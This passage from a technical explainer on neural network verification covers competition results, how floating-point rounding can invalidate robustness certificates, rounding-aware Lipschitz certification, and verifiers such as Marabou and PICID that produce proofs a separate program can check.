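The guesses are still often right on networks with few inputs. SobolBox answered every problem correctly on two benchmarks whose networks have two and four inputs, and it received no penalties for its 115 "unsat" answers about the aircraft networks, which have five. It received two penalties on the image-generation benchmark, which also has five inputs. In both cases, other tools had found counterexamples, as would happen if SobolBox's samples had missed the violations. Across the main track, SobolBox received credit for 204 "unsat" answers, each scored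 the same as a proved one.

Two other entrants, NNV and n2v, include an optional statistical method that scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. An "unsat" in the results can therefore mean a proof, a statistical estimate or a failed search, depending on the tool and its settings.

### A verifier written by an AI coding tool

Vibecheck took second place in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning built mainly by telling an AI model what to write. It combines most of the established techniques, including zonotopes, optimized slopes like those of α-CROWN, and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Vibecheck solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties.

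No other tool produced a valid counterexample to any of Vibecheck's 1,947 "unsat" answers. The evidence that these answers are correct is strongest on benchmarks where counterexamples are common, such as safeNLP, where Vibecheck solved all 1,080 problems and 662 of the specifications are violated. It is much weaker for the 111 vision-transformer specifications Vibecheck reported as true, because nobody found a counterexample on that benchmark. The same caution applies to verifiers written by people. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want to require tools to submit a proof with every "unsat" answer, so that users no longer have to trust the verifier's code.

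## Certificates for exact arithmetic and networks that round

The proofs so far treat a network as a function on real numbers. Computers run networks in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the result of almost every operation. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, so just above 2^53 (about 9 quadrillion) it has room only for even whole numbers. The sum 2^53 + 1 rounds back to 2^53, which gives

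(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0, but (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1.

In exact arithmetic both results are 1.

Rounding can invalidate a certificate in two ways. A verifier may round while computing U and report a number below the true violation value V. Or U may correctly bound the real-valued function, while the deployed network rounds and produces outputs that this function never produces. Szász and colleagues (ICML 2025) distinguish two corresponding kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier bounds the real-valued output even though it computes in floating point itself, while a practically sound verifier bounds the outputs that the deployed network produces.

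### Rounding inside the verifier

Suppose the last step in computing a bound is U = (2^53 + 1) − 2^53. Ordinary rounding gives 0, which would count as a proof that the specification holds, although the correct bound is 1. Real bound calculations seldom involve numbers this large, but a tiny error has the same effect when U is close to zero.

Interval arithmetic has a simple remedy called outward rounding, which rounds the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up. Here 2^53 + 1 lies in the interval [2^53, 2^53 + 2], and subtracting 2^53 gives [0, 2]. The bound U = 2 is loose but sound. The intervals stay sound through any number of steps, as they do through the layers of a network.

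Optimization solvers are harder to trust. A mixed-integer solver accepts values that miss a constraint by a small tolerance, and it discards a case when its bound looks good enough. A rounding error in one such comparison can make the solver discard the case that contains the counterexample, and the final answer won't show that this happened. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) reports that these solvers typically work in floating point without modelling real arithmetic exactly. Exact and conservative versions exist, but they are slow, and nobody had applied them to neural networks when the paper was written.

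For linear programs, any multipliers give a sound bound by weak duality. A verifier can therefore ignore the optimum the solver reports and recompute the bound from the solver's approximate multipliers, using outward rounding. Proof checkers that use exact fractions avoid rounding altogether.

False certificates of this kind can be found by searching for them. Jia and Rinard studied MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on the solver Gurobi, with networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For some images that MIPVerify had certified, they found other images inside the certified ball that the running network classified differently. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) constructed networks whose actual robustness differed from what a complete verifier computed.

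Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable to rounding errors because they certify every input ball on which the specification holds, however small the margin. V changes continuously as the centre of the ball moves, so if the network is robust around some inputs and misclassifies others, V must cross zero somewhere between them. Jia and Rinard use this argument to prove that there are always inputs for which V is negative but arbitrarily close to zero. A complete verifier certifies these inputs, even though the slightest rounding can change the class. An incomplete verifier usually certifies only inputs for which V is further below zero, because its bound is loose, and this slack may exceed the rounding error.

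### One network file, many functions

The second problem remains even if the verifier makes no numerical error. A network file lists the layers and weights but usually does not specify the order in which a computer adds up the products. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, point out that this is true of ONNX, the exchange format used in the verification competition. Libraries use an order that suits the processor. Jia and Rinard ran five PyTorch implementations of the same convolutional layer, and the outputs usually differed.

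Rounding can also break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. The SoftSign activation, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, but Manino and colleagues give two inputs for which it does decrease in single precision, the 32-bit format that most networks use. At x = 15 the result is 15/16 = 0.9375. The second input is about 15.0000029, and adding 1 should give 16.0000029. But numbers just above 16 are about 0.0000019 apart in this format, so the sum rounds up to about 16.0000038. This makes the denominator slightly too large, and the quotient falls to about 0.9374999. The program therefore violates the monotonicity specification even though a certificate for the real function is correct.

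Szász and colleagues therefore state the specification for the deployed network:

for every x in S and every output y that the environment can produce for x, y lies in the allowed set.

The environment is everything that affects the arithmetic, such as the processor, the library and the number format. One input can have several possible outputs, so the statement covers all of them. On a parallel processor, for instance, the order of additions may depend on which part of the calculation finishes first.

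Two of their results describe when interval bounds satisfy this stronger specification. By Proposition 6.1, the bounds cover the deployed output if the interval calculation follows the deployed network's known order of operations. This is because rounding to the nearest number gives a result no lower than rounding down and no higher than rounding up, and the interval's ends extend at least that far. The verifier must not use a finer number format than the network, or its intervals could be too narrow. The interval [0, 2] from the previous example contains both the exact answer, 1, and the rounded answer, 0.

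By Proposition 6.2, the bounds can miss the deployed output when the verifier and the deployed program perform the operations in different orders. Suppose the verifier computes (2^53 − 2^53) + 1. No step needs rounding, and the resulting interval, [1, 1], is exact for real numbers. But a deployed program that computes (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 outputs 0, which is outside the interval. If the specification requires an output above 0.5, the program violates it even though the verifier has proved it.

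Checking every order of addition separately is infeasible. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time, even counting a + b and b + a as the same, and a neuron that takes an MNIST image as input adds 784 products.

Szász and colleagues constructed networks whose behaviour depends on the environment and tested several existing verifiers on them, using 100 MNIST images. Every verifier configuration failed on at least two of the networks. This is strong evidence that none of the tested tools protects a user from a malicious supplier, but it is little evidence about networks that nobody designed to deceive a verifier.

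### Fixing the order or the arithmetic

One option is to specify the order of operations and make the deployed program follow it. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding is then practically sound by Proposition 6.1. However, the certificate holds only for programs that use this order, so a library update or a new processor may invalidate it. Fixing the order also loses the speed that libraries gain by reordering operations.

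Tighter methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly multiply together the weights of different layers in their backward pass, which the deployed network never does. Outward rounding makes their bounds sound for the network in exact arithmetic, but because the calculation doesn't mirror the network's, the bounds need extra terms to cover the network's own rounding.

Another solution is to replace floating point with fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number is a whole multiple of one small step. Addition is then exact as long as the sum stays in range, so the order no longer matters. With 64-bit integers, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 is 1 in any order. Jia and Rinard recommend such quantized networks. But rounding the weights and activations to whole steps changes the function the network computes, so a certificate for the original network doesn't apply to the quantized one. The verifier has to analyse the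 quantized network itself, including wherever it rounds a product back to a whole number of steps.

### Verifying the program itself

A deployed network is a computer program, and software verifiers already reason about programs bit by bit. Manino and colleagues tested whether these tools can handle neural networks. They assembled 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program comes with a specification, of which 450 should hold and 462 should fail. For functions of one variable, they could check this by trying every 32-bit number. For most of the others, the answer follows from how the program was built.

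Eight verifiers ran with the settings their developers had chosen for the 2024 software verification competition. Each had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per problem.

| Verifier | Correct | False "violated" | False "holds" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
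| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, 11 percent of the verdicts were correct and 3 percent were wrong. Most of the 225 wrong verdicts were false alarms, which waste time but don't certify anything. Only 10 claimed that a false specification holds. But the tools together produced only 255 correct proofs out of a possible 3,600.

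Size is the main obstacle. The average verifier solved 42 percent of the problems about single layers with 2 to 10 inputs, but less than 10 percent in every category of complete networks. ESBMC, the best of the tools that made no errors, solved 16 of 108 problems in one such category, and it found only counterexamples for layers wider than four neurons. The researchers help develop ESBMC but say they did not adapt it for the study. By comparison, the competition for neural network verifiers includes networks with millions of parameters.

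Functions such as exp and tanh also cause difficulty, because the C language leaves their exact rounding to each library. When the researchers supplied explicit code for these functions, most of the false alarms from CBMC and Pinaka disappeared. But the tools then had more code to analyse, and ESBMC solved fewer problems.

Two categories come from the neural network competition, and translating them into C showed the difference between the two kinds of soundness. The competition's verifiers had shown 208 specifications to be false, but the researchers dropped two of these because the counterexamples no longer worked in the C program. They had no similar way to check the specifications that the verifiers had reported as true, so they had to trust those verdicts.

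Progress since then has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 problems correctly but gave ten wrong answers, while the 2026 version solved 114 and gave no wrong answers. An earlier edition of the benchmark had exposed a bug, unrelated to neural networks, in one of ESBMC's general algorithms. After that edition was released, ESBMC's wrong verdicts fell from 295 to zero.

### Adding the rounding error to the bound

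The remaining reply keeps the real-valued proof and adds a proven limit on how far the deployed network can stray from it. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, does this for a certificate that is quick to compute. A Lipschitz constant L limits how much F can change per unit of Euclidean distance in the input, so

U = F(x0) + Lε

is a sound bound over the Euclidean ball of radius ε. To find L, one multiplies the spectral norms of the layers. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors.

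In the two-neuron network with a correct logit of 2.5, each of the two layers has spectral norm √2, so L = 2 and U = −2.5 + 2ε. This proves the specification for every ε below 1.25. Here U happens to equal V exactly. In deep networks the product of the norms is usually far too large, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most.

The deployed network has no useful Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make its outputs differ by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The proof therefore uses the real-valued function. Let G be the value of F that the deployed network produces.

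1. At x0, the real value F(x0) is at most G(x0) + E0, where E0 limits the rounding error at that input.
2. Moving from x0 to any x in the ball raises F by at most Lε.
3. At x, the deployed value G(x) is at most F(x) + E1, where E1 limits the rounding error everywhere in the ball.

If G(x0) + Lε + E0 + E1 is below zero for every rival class, the deployed network gives the same answer for every input in the ball that its number format can represent.

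To compute E0 and E1, Murray follows the error through the layers. Each layer stretches the error it receives by roughly its spectral norm and adds new rounding error of its own. For a sum of n products, the new error is at most

((1 + u)^n − 1) × (sum of the absolute values of the products),

where u is 2^−24 in single precision. This classical bound holds for every order of addition, so the certificate doesn't depend on knowing the order. For 784 products the factor is about 0.00005. A separate check rules out overflow, which occurs when a number is too large for the format.

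In the two-neuron network, E0 and E1 add up to about 0.0000014 near ε = 1.25, and the radius the method can prove shrinks by less than a millionth. Larger networks lose more. The table gives certified accuracy in percent for six fully connected ReLU networks in single precision. HIGGS contains particle physics measurements, the two EMNIST tasks use handwritten characters, and Fashion MNIST uses small pictures of clothing.

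| Task | ε (Euclidean) | Standard accuracy | Certified, real arithmetic | Certified, with rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.40 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.10 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.74 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 71.91 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 83.07 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
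| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 83.59 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

Covering the rounding loses at most 3.6 points on five of the tasks and 19 points on CIFAR-10. The loss is larger on CIFAR-10 because rounding error grows with the size of the numbers, whereas the Lε term grows with the radius ε. CIFAR-10 images have many more input values and the radius is smaller, so the Euclidean length of a typical test image is about 200 times ε, compared with about 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST task. This makes the average rounding term on CIFAR-10 slightly larger than the average Lε term. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one point.

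Much of this loss comes from the worst-case error formula, not from actual rounding. In the last column, the certifier also runs the network in double precision on each test image, measures the rounding error there, and uses the measured activation sizes to reduce E1. This recovers more than half of the loss on CIFAR-10. The method is for testing a model before deployment, because it requires an additional run for each input.

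Murray compared the Lipschitz method with GPUPoly, the GPU version of DeepPoly, which also accounts for rounding in the network. GPUPoly attaches an error to each product in its analysis, and these errors compound across the width and depth of the network. GPUPoly's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.26 percent in real arithmetic to 3.00 percent in single precision, even though the comparison favoured GPUPoly by leaving out part of the rounding error. On MNIST it lost almost nothing. The figures for the two methods aren't strictly comparable, because GPUPoly certified a smaller ℓ∞ ball inside the Euclidean one. The Lipschitz method took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, and GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor.

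The certifier must also control its own rounding error, particularly when it computes spectral norms. An earlier certifier by Tobler and colleagues used exact fractions, which took tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Murray's program does most of this work in double precision and adds a proven limit on the error. It took about 20 seconds for the whole network, and its norms agreed with the exact method's to about ten digits.

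The Rocq proof assistant has checked the mathematical theory, assuming some standard facts about matrix norms, but not the certifier itself, which is about 2,000 lines of Python. The method covers fully connected networks whose activations need no rounding, such as ReLU, and it assumes the processor follows the usual floating-point standard. It doesn't yet cover processors that combine several operations into one or specialised low-precision hardware.

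### Networks with a clear margin

Most verifiers in the competition, including α,β-CROWN, assume that both the network and their own calculations use real arithmetic. For an ordinary network in single precision, this assumption probably does little harm. Murray searched for false certificates on three image classifiers that Tobler and colleagues had certified in exact arithmetic. Murray found them for all three, but only with specially chosen images next to a decision boundary and radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on every certified test image found no perturbation that changed the running network's classification, though it could have missed one.

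The linear classifier from the first section, with F = x1 − 2x2 and V = −1.5 + 3ε, shows why. Computing F in single precision near ε = 0.5 causes an error of at most about 0.0000005. The real-valued specification holds for every ε below 0.5, and rounding could make it fail only when V is within that error of zero, which requires ε above about 0.4999998.

A user could therefore ask the verifier to prove U ≤ −0.001 instead of U ≤ 0. This would be ample for the classifier above, but a guessed margin does not protect against an adversary who controls the weights. Murray altered the MNIST network to make its rounding errors about a million times larger while hardly changing the real-valued function. Its accuracy fell from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the exact-arithmetic certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the search found an ordinary 8-bit image within the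 standard radius that the running network classified differently. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9 percent of the total. The rounding-aware certifier certified no images on any of the altered networks.

How much rounding matters depends largely on where the network came from. For a network trained in the usual way and run in single precision, inputs outside the ball are a greater risk than rounding. But someone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a stranger's network, a case that Jia and Rinard raise, cannot rely on a certificate that ignores rounding.

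Lower precision makes the problem harder even for ordinary networks. Manino and colleagues note that some accelerators favour 16-bit and 8-bit formats. In 16-bit floating point with 11 significant binary digits, Murray's error factor for a sum of 784 products is about 0.47, so the bound on the rounding error is nearly half the sum of the products' absolute values. The search found false certificates at radii of about 0.0004 to 0.009, still well below the standard radii, but neither Murray's certifier nor GPUPoly could certify any image in this format. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, which causes much less error, and Murray expects that modelling this would make useful certificates feasible.

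## Proofs that a second program can check

A user can check a counterexample, but an answer of "holds" normally comes with nothing to check. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) modified the verifier Marabou to accompany each "holds" answer with a proof that a much simpler program can check. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that did this.

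Another option would be to prove the verifier itself correct. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) call this close to infeasible for a mature tool like Marabou, a complex library for several platforms. Developers of SMT solvers, which combine a search over true-or-false choices with reasoning about arithmetic, had the same problem and also turned to proofs that a second program can check.

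Marabou's proof is a tree that mirrors its search. Each inner node splits a case in two by the sign of one ReLU's input. At each leaf, the linear constraints alone rule out a violation, and the leaf stores the multipliers that prove this.

### Farkas' lemma

Let v be the list of all the values in the network, including inputs and outputs. At a leaf, these values must satisfy linear equations, Av = 0, and each must lie between a lower and an upper bound, l ≤ v ≤ u. One of the bounds expresses the violation. In the form that Isac and colleagues use, Farkas' lemma states that exactly one of the following is true:

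1. some v satisfies all the equations and bounds;
2. there is a list w of multipliers, one per equation, such that w·Av < 0 for every v within the bounds.

They cannot both be true, because if v satisfies the equations, then Av = 0, so w·Av is 0 and not negative. This is the weak duality argument again, with w as the Lagrange multipliers.

To check the multipliers w, a program multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results and collects the terms. It then replaces each variable with its upper bound if the variable's coefficient is positive and with its lower bound if the coefficient is negative. If the total is below zero, no violation exists in this case.

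The checker relies only on the easy half of the lemma. The harder half guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the constraints contradict each other. Marabou can find them with little extra computation because the simplex algorithm, which it uses to solve linear programs, adds multiples of equations to one another. The modified version records those multiples.

### The proof for the two-neuron network

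For the two-neuron network with F = h1 + h2 − 2.5, let s stand for h1 + h2. The equations are

x1 + x2 − z1 = 0, x1 − x2 − z2 = 0 and h1 + h2 − s = 0.

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and a violation requires s ≥ 2.5. A split adds the constraints z ≤ 0 and h = 0 on the inactive side, and z ≥ 0 and z − h = 0 on the active side. The tree splits on z1 first, then on z2 only where z1 ≥ 0.

In the leaf where both neurons are active there are five equations. With the multiplier 1 on each, they add up to

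2x1 − s = 0.

But x1 is at most 1 and s is at least 2.5, so the left side is at most −0.5, a contradiction. In the leaf with z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, adding the first and third equations to z1 − h1 = 0 gives x1 + x2 + h2 − s = 0. Here h2 is 0, so the left side is again at most −0.5.

In the leaf with z1 ≤ 0, the second neuron's input z2 can still have either sign. The triangle relaxation's upper line, h2 ≤ z2/2 + 1, gives h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. The table shows the multipliers on the input bounds in each leaf.

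| Leaf | h1 + h2 is at most | On x1 ≤ 1 | On x2 ≤ 1 | On x2 ≥ −1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2x1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The upper line in the first leaf is valid only if z2 lies in [−2, 2], so the proof must establish that too. Marabou's proofs can avoid the line by using lemmas, which are bounds that follow from the shape of the ReLU and not from the equations alone. One permitted rule is that if z ≤ a and a ≥ 0, then h ≤ a. The second equation implies z2 ≤ 2, so the rule gives h2 ≤ 2. The third equation by itself then has a left side of at most 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5.

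### What the checker does

Isac and colleagues describe the checker's work as a walk through the tree.

1. At the root, it confirms that the equations, bounds and ReLUs match the original problem.
2. At each inner node, it confirms that the branches are the two phases of a ReLU in the network, and it adds the new equations and bounds to each branch.
3. For each lemma, it checks the multipliers behind the bound that the lemma starts from and confirms that the rule is on an agreed list.
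4. At each leaf, it combines the equations with the given multipliers and confirms that the result is negative.

The second step checks that the cases cover the whole input set. Since z1 and z2 are each either at most 0 or at least 0, the three leaves above include every input in the square. If the proof left out the last leaf, the multipliers in the other two would still pass, but the proof would not rule out a violation where x1 ≥ |x2|, which is a quarter of the square.

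The checker doesn't search, choose splits or solve linear programs, and it never needs to divide. It also doesn't matter how the verifier found the multipliers. Suppose rounding changes the first multiplier in the last leaf from 1 to 1.001. The combination becomes

2.001x1 + 0.001x2 − 0.001z1 − s,

which is at most −0.498, so the leaf still passes. If a violation required only s ≥ 2.001, the same error would make the result 0.001, and the checker would reject the leaf even though no violation exists there. A failed check is therefore a warning and does not show that the verifier's answer is wrong.

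### Proofs about aircraft networks

Isac and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Marabou returned "holds" for 113 of 180 problems. The proofs for those 113 had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, about 13,000 per problem.

The check failed on 77 leaves, about one in 19,000. These were in 16 problems, and the other 97 proofs passed. The researchers then gave each failed leaf to cvc5, an SMT solver that uses sound arithmetic. It proved all 77 cases in under 20 seconds each, so Marabou's answers had been right and only the multipliers were faulty. SMT solvers are too slow to verify whole networks, but here cvc5 only had to check small leftover cases.

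Writing the proofs added an average of 5.7 percent to Marabou's running time. Checking them was on average 66.5 percent faster than solving the problems. The researchers had turned off the parts of Marabou that tighten bounds in ways it could not justify in a proof, so the full slowdown may be larger than 5.7 percent.

The overhead stays low partly because of how Marabou stores the reasons for its bounds. A run can tighten bounds many thousands of times, and most of those bounds play no part in the final contradiction. Marabou keeps only two lists of multipliers per variable, one for the current lower bound and one for the current upper bound. When Marabou uses tightened bounds to derive a new one, it combines their lists so that the new bound refers directly to the original bounds.

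The method covers ReLU and other piecewise linear functions. It could not have checked Marabou's results on vision transformers in the 2023 competition, because those networks also contain products and exponentials.

### Who checks the checker

Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and computes in floating point, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. It could therefore accept a bad leaf through a rounding error of its own. Desmartin and colleagues rewrote it as Imarabou in Imandra, a system in which one can both run a program and prove theorems about it. Imarabou uses exact arithmetic, and Imandra has verified proofs of three facts about it:

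- if the multipliers in a leaf pass the check, the leaf's constraints have no solution;
- the two sides of a ReLU split cover every possibility;
- each of Marabou's eight rules for lemmas is valid.

Desmartin and colleagues left to future work the theorem that combines these facts, namely that the specification holds whenever Imarabou accepts a proof.

Desmartin and colleagues compared the two checkers on 90 problems about a network that steers a small robot. Both accepted every proof. Marabou took about 0.92 seconds to solve a problem and write the proof. Its own unverified checker took about 0.05 seconds to check the proof, while Imarabou took about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. They believe much of the difference comes from data structures they chose to make the theorems easier to prove.

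*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), a newer verifier, doesn't need a custom checker. It combines Marabou with a satisfiability solver and writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. An Alethe proof is a sequence of small steps. Each step names a rule and the earlier steps it depends on, and the last step derives a contradiction. Carcara, an existing program, can check these proofs. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it uses exact arithmetic and has far less code than PICID. For a stricter check, other software can translate Alethe proofs into Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant.

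More than 99 percent of PICID's proofs passed the check. PICID gave one false "holds" answer in the experiments, and the proof helped locate the steps that could have caused it.

These formats suit verifiers that solve linear programs. α,β-CROWN instead bounds each case with a backward pass, whose slopes and multipliers it finds by gradient steps. A proof could store each case with its slopes and multipliers. The checker would confirm that every slope is between 0 and 1 and that no sign multiplier is negative, then run one backward pass per case without optimization. *TorchLean* (2026) follows this general plan in Lean, another proof assistant. It treats outside solvers as untrusted, and a small checker compares the bounds they export with a definition of the network in Lean. The developers are still working on a full version of α,β-CROWN inside Lean.

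### Proving a method or a certifier correct

An alternative to checking every answer is to prove once that a method always gives sound bounds. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) introduces ProveSound, which does this automatically for bounding rules written in a special language. For the triangle's upper line, for instance, it must prove that h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for every interval with l < 0 < u and every z in it. Its proofs apply to networks with any number of layers. But another program that implements the same rules can still contain bugs, such as auto_LiRPA's error with average pooling.

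If a certifier is simple enough, the code that runs can itself be verified. Tobler and colleagues chose a Lipschitz certifier for this reason in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025). Their program bounds the network's Lipschitz constants once and then checks each output's margin against them. They proved both stages correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Users don't have to store or check any proofs, but the certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks.

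Murray found false certificates from this certifier. On the altered Fashion MNIST network, the search refuted 204 certificates, or 2.5 percent of those issued. The Dafny proof covers networks that compute with exact real numbers, but the networks in Murray's tests round, so the false certificates don't come from a mistake in the proof.

Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop the Rocq proofs for the later method, which accounts for rounding. Rocq can reject a wrong proof whoever wrote it, but it can't check whether a definition matches the intended mathematics. A person still has to check that, so Murray personally audited the definitions, the axioms and the main theorem statements.

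### What a checked proof leaves to trust

With a checked proof, users don't have to trust the verifier's search, its heuristics or any solver it calls. If the checker uses exact arithmetic, they don't have to trust the verifier's rounding either. The table shows how this applies to the kinds of error described in earlier sections.

| Error | Does checking the proof expose it? |
|---|---|
| A solver wrongly finds no violation in a case | Yes, because no valid multipliers exist |
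| The verifier skips a case | Yes, because a branch is missing |
| The verifier rounds a bound too low | Yes, if the checker computes exactly |
| Preprocessing makes a neuron's interval too narrow | Only if the proof also justifies that interval |
| The verifier misreads the network file | Only if the checker reads the file itself, and reads it correctly |
| The specification omits a rival class | No |
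| The deployed network rounds differently | No |

Marabou simplifies the problem and tightens some bounds before it starts recording a proof. Neither the 2022 proofs nor PICID's cover this preprocessing, which is the gap described in the fourth row. The bug in the earlier example gave z1 and z2 the interval [−0.5, 0.5] and so appeared to prove the false specification with correct logit 1.5. If that bug were in the main search, the proof would fail, since no multipliers can derive z1 ≤ 0.5 from x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1, but if it were in preprocessing, the checker could receive the interval as part of the problem and accept the false proof.

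The checker must also be correct. If its developers prove theorems about it, as Desmartin and colleagues did, users must instead trust the proof assistant and the software and hardware that run the checker. Many other projects use the same proof assistants, so errors in a proof assistant are more likely to be found than errors in a checker with few users.

### Cost and scale

The main practical objection to these proofs is that they can be very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of Marabou's proofs depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Each leaf also needs a multiplier for every equation. The aircraft networks averaged 13,000 leaves. With that many leaves, a network with 10,000 equations would need about a gigabyte for the leaf multipliers alone, at eight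 bytes each. Lemmas add more lists of multipliers, each as long as a leaf's.

Many of those lemmas are unnecessary. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) removes them by working backwards from each leaf. The program finds the bounds that the leaf's contradiction uses, traces the lemmas that those bounds depend on, directly or through other lemmas, and deletes the rest. In the two-neuron network, Marabou might derive both h1 ≤ 2 and h2 ≤ 2 at the root. Only the leaf with z1 ≤ 0 uses either bound, and it uses h2 ≤ 2, so h1 ≤ 2 can be deleted.

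A second step looks for a smaller set of lemmas that is still enough to derive each contradiction. Across several benchmarks, the best version of the algorithm made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller on average and cut checking time by 30 to 88 percent, but added 7 to 20 percent to the verifier's running time. Because it deletes lemmas during the search, it also reduces the memory the verifier needs.

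Proofs can also save time. Ehlers's program needed an extra calculation to find which signs are enough to rule out a violation, such as z2 ≤ 0 alone in the two-neuron network. PICID extracts such facts from its proofs and passes them to the satisfiability solver, which then avoids the cases already ruled out. PICID was considerably faster than an existing neural network verifier and an SMT solver that also write Alethe proofs.

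A proof tree can be exponentially large in the worst case, but only if the verifier's search was too, because the tree has no more leaves than the search that produced it. A search that finishes therefore yields a finite list of cases to check, and different computers can check different branches at the same time. The harder problem is the time needed to check each leaf. α,β-CROWN processes many cases at once on a graphics processor in floating point, and a checker as slow as Imarabou could need days for a search that took minutes. A user could run a fast checker on every answer and reserve an exact checker for the few that matter most.

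Zhou and colleagues also object that a proof-producing verifier is tied to one base tool and does not test others. This is one reason they built SoundnessBench, which works with any verifier. A shared proof format would partly answer the objection, since any tool could produce proofs for the same checker.

Ladner and colleagues already use standard formats for networks, specifications and counterexamples in the verification competition. A proof format for all the competition's benchmarks would have to cover transformers and networks with curved activations, but PICID's proofs so far cover only ReLU networks.
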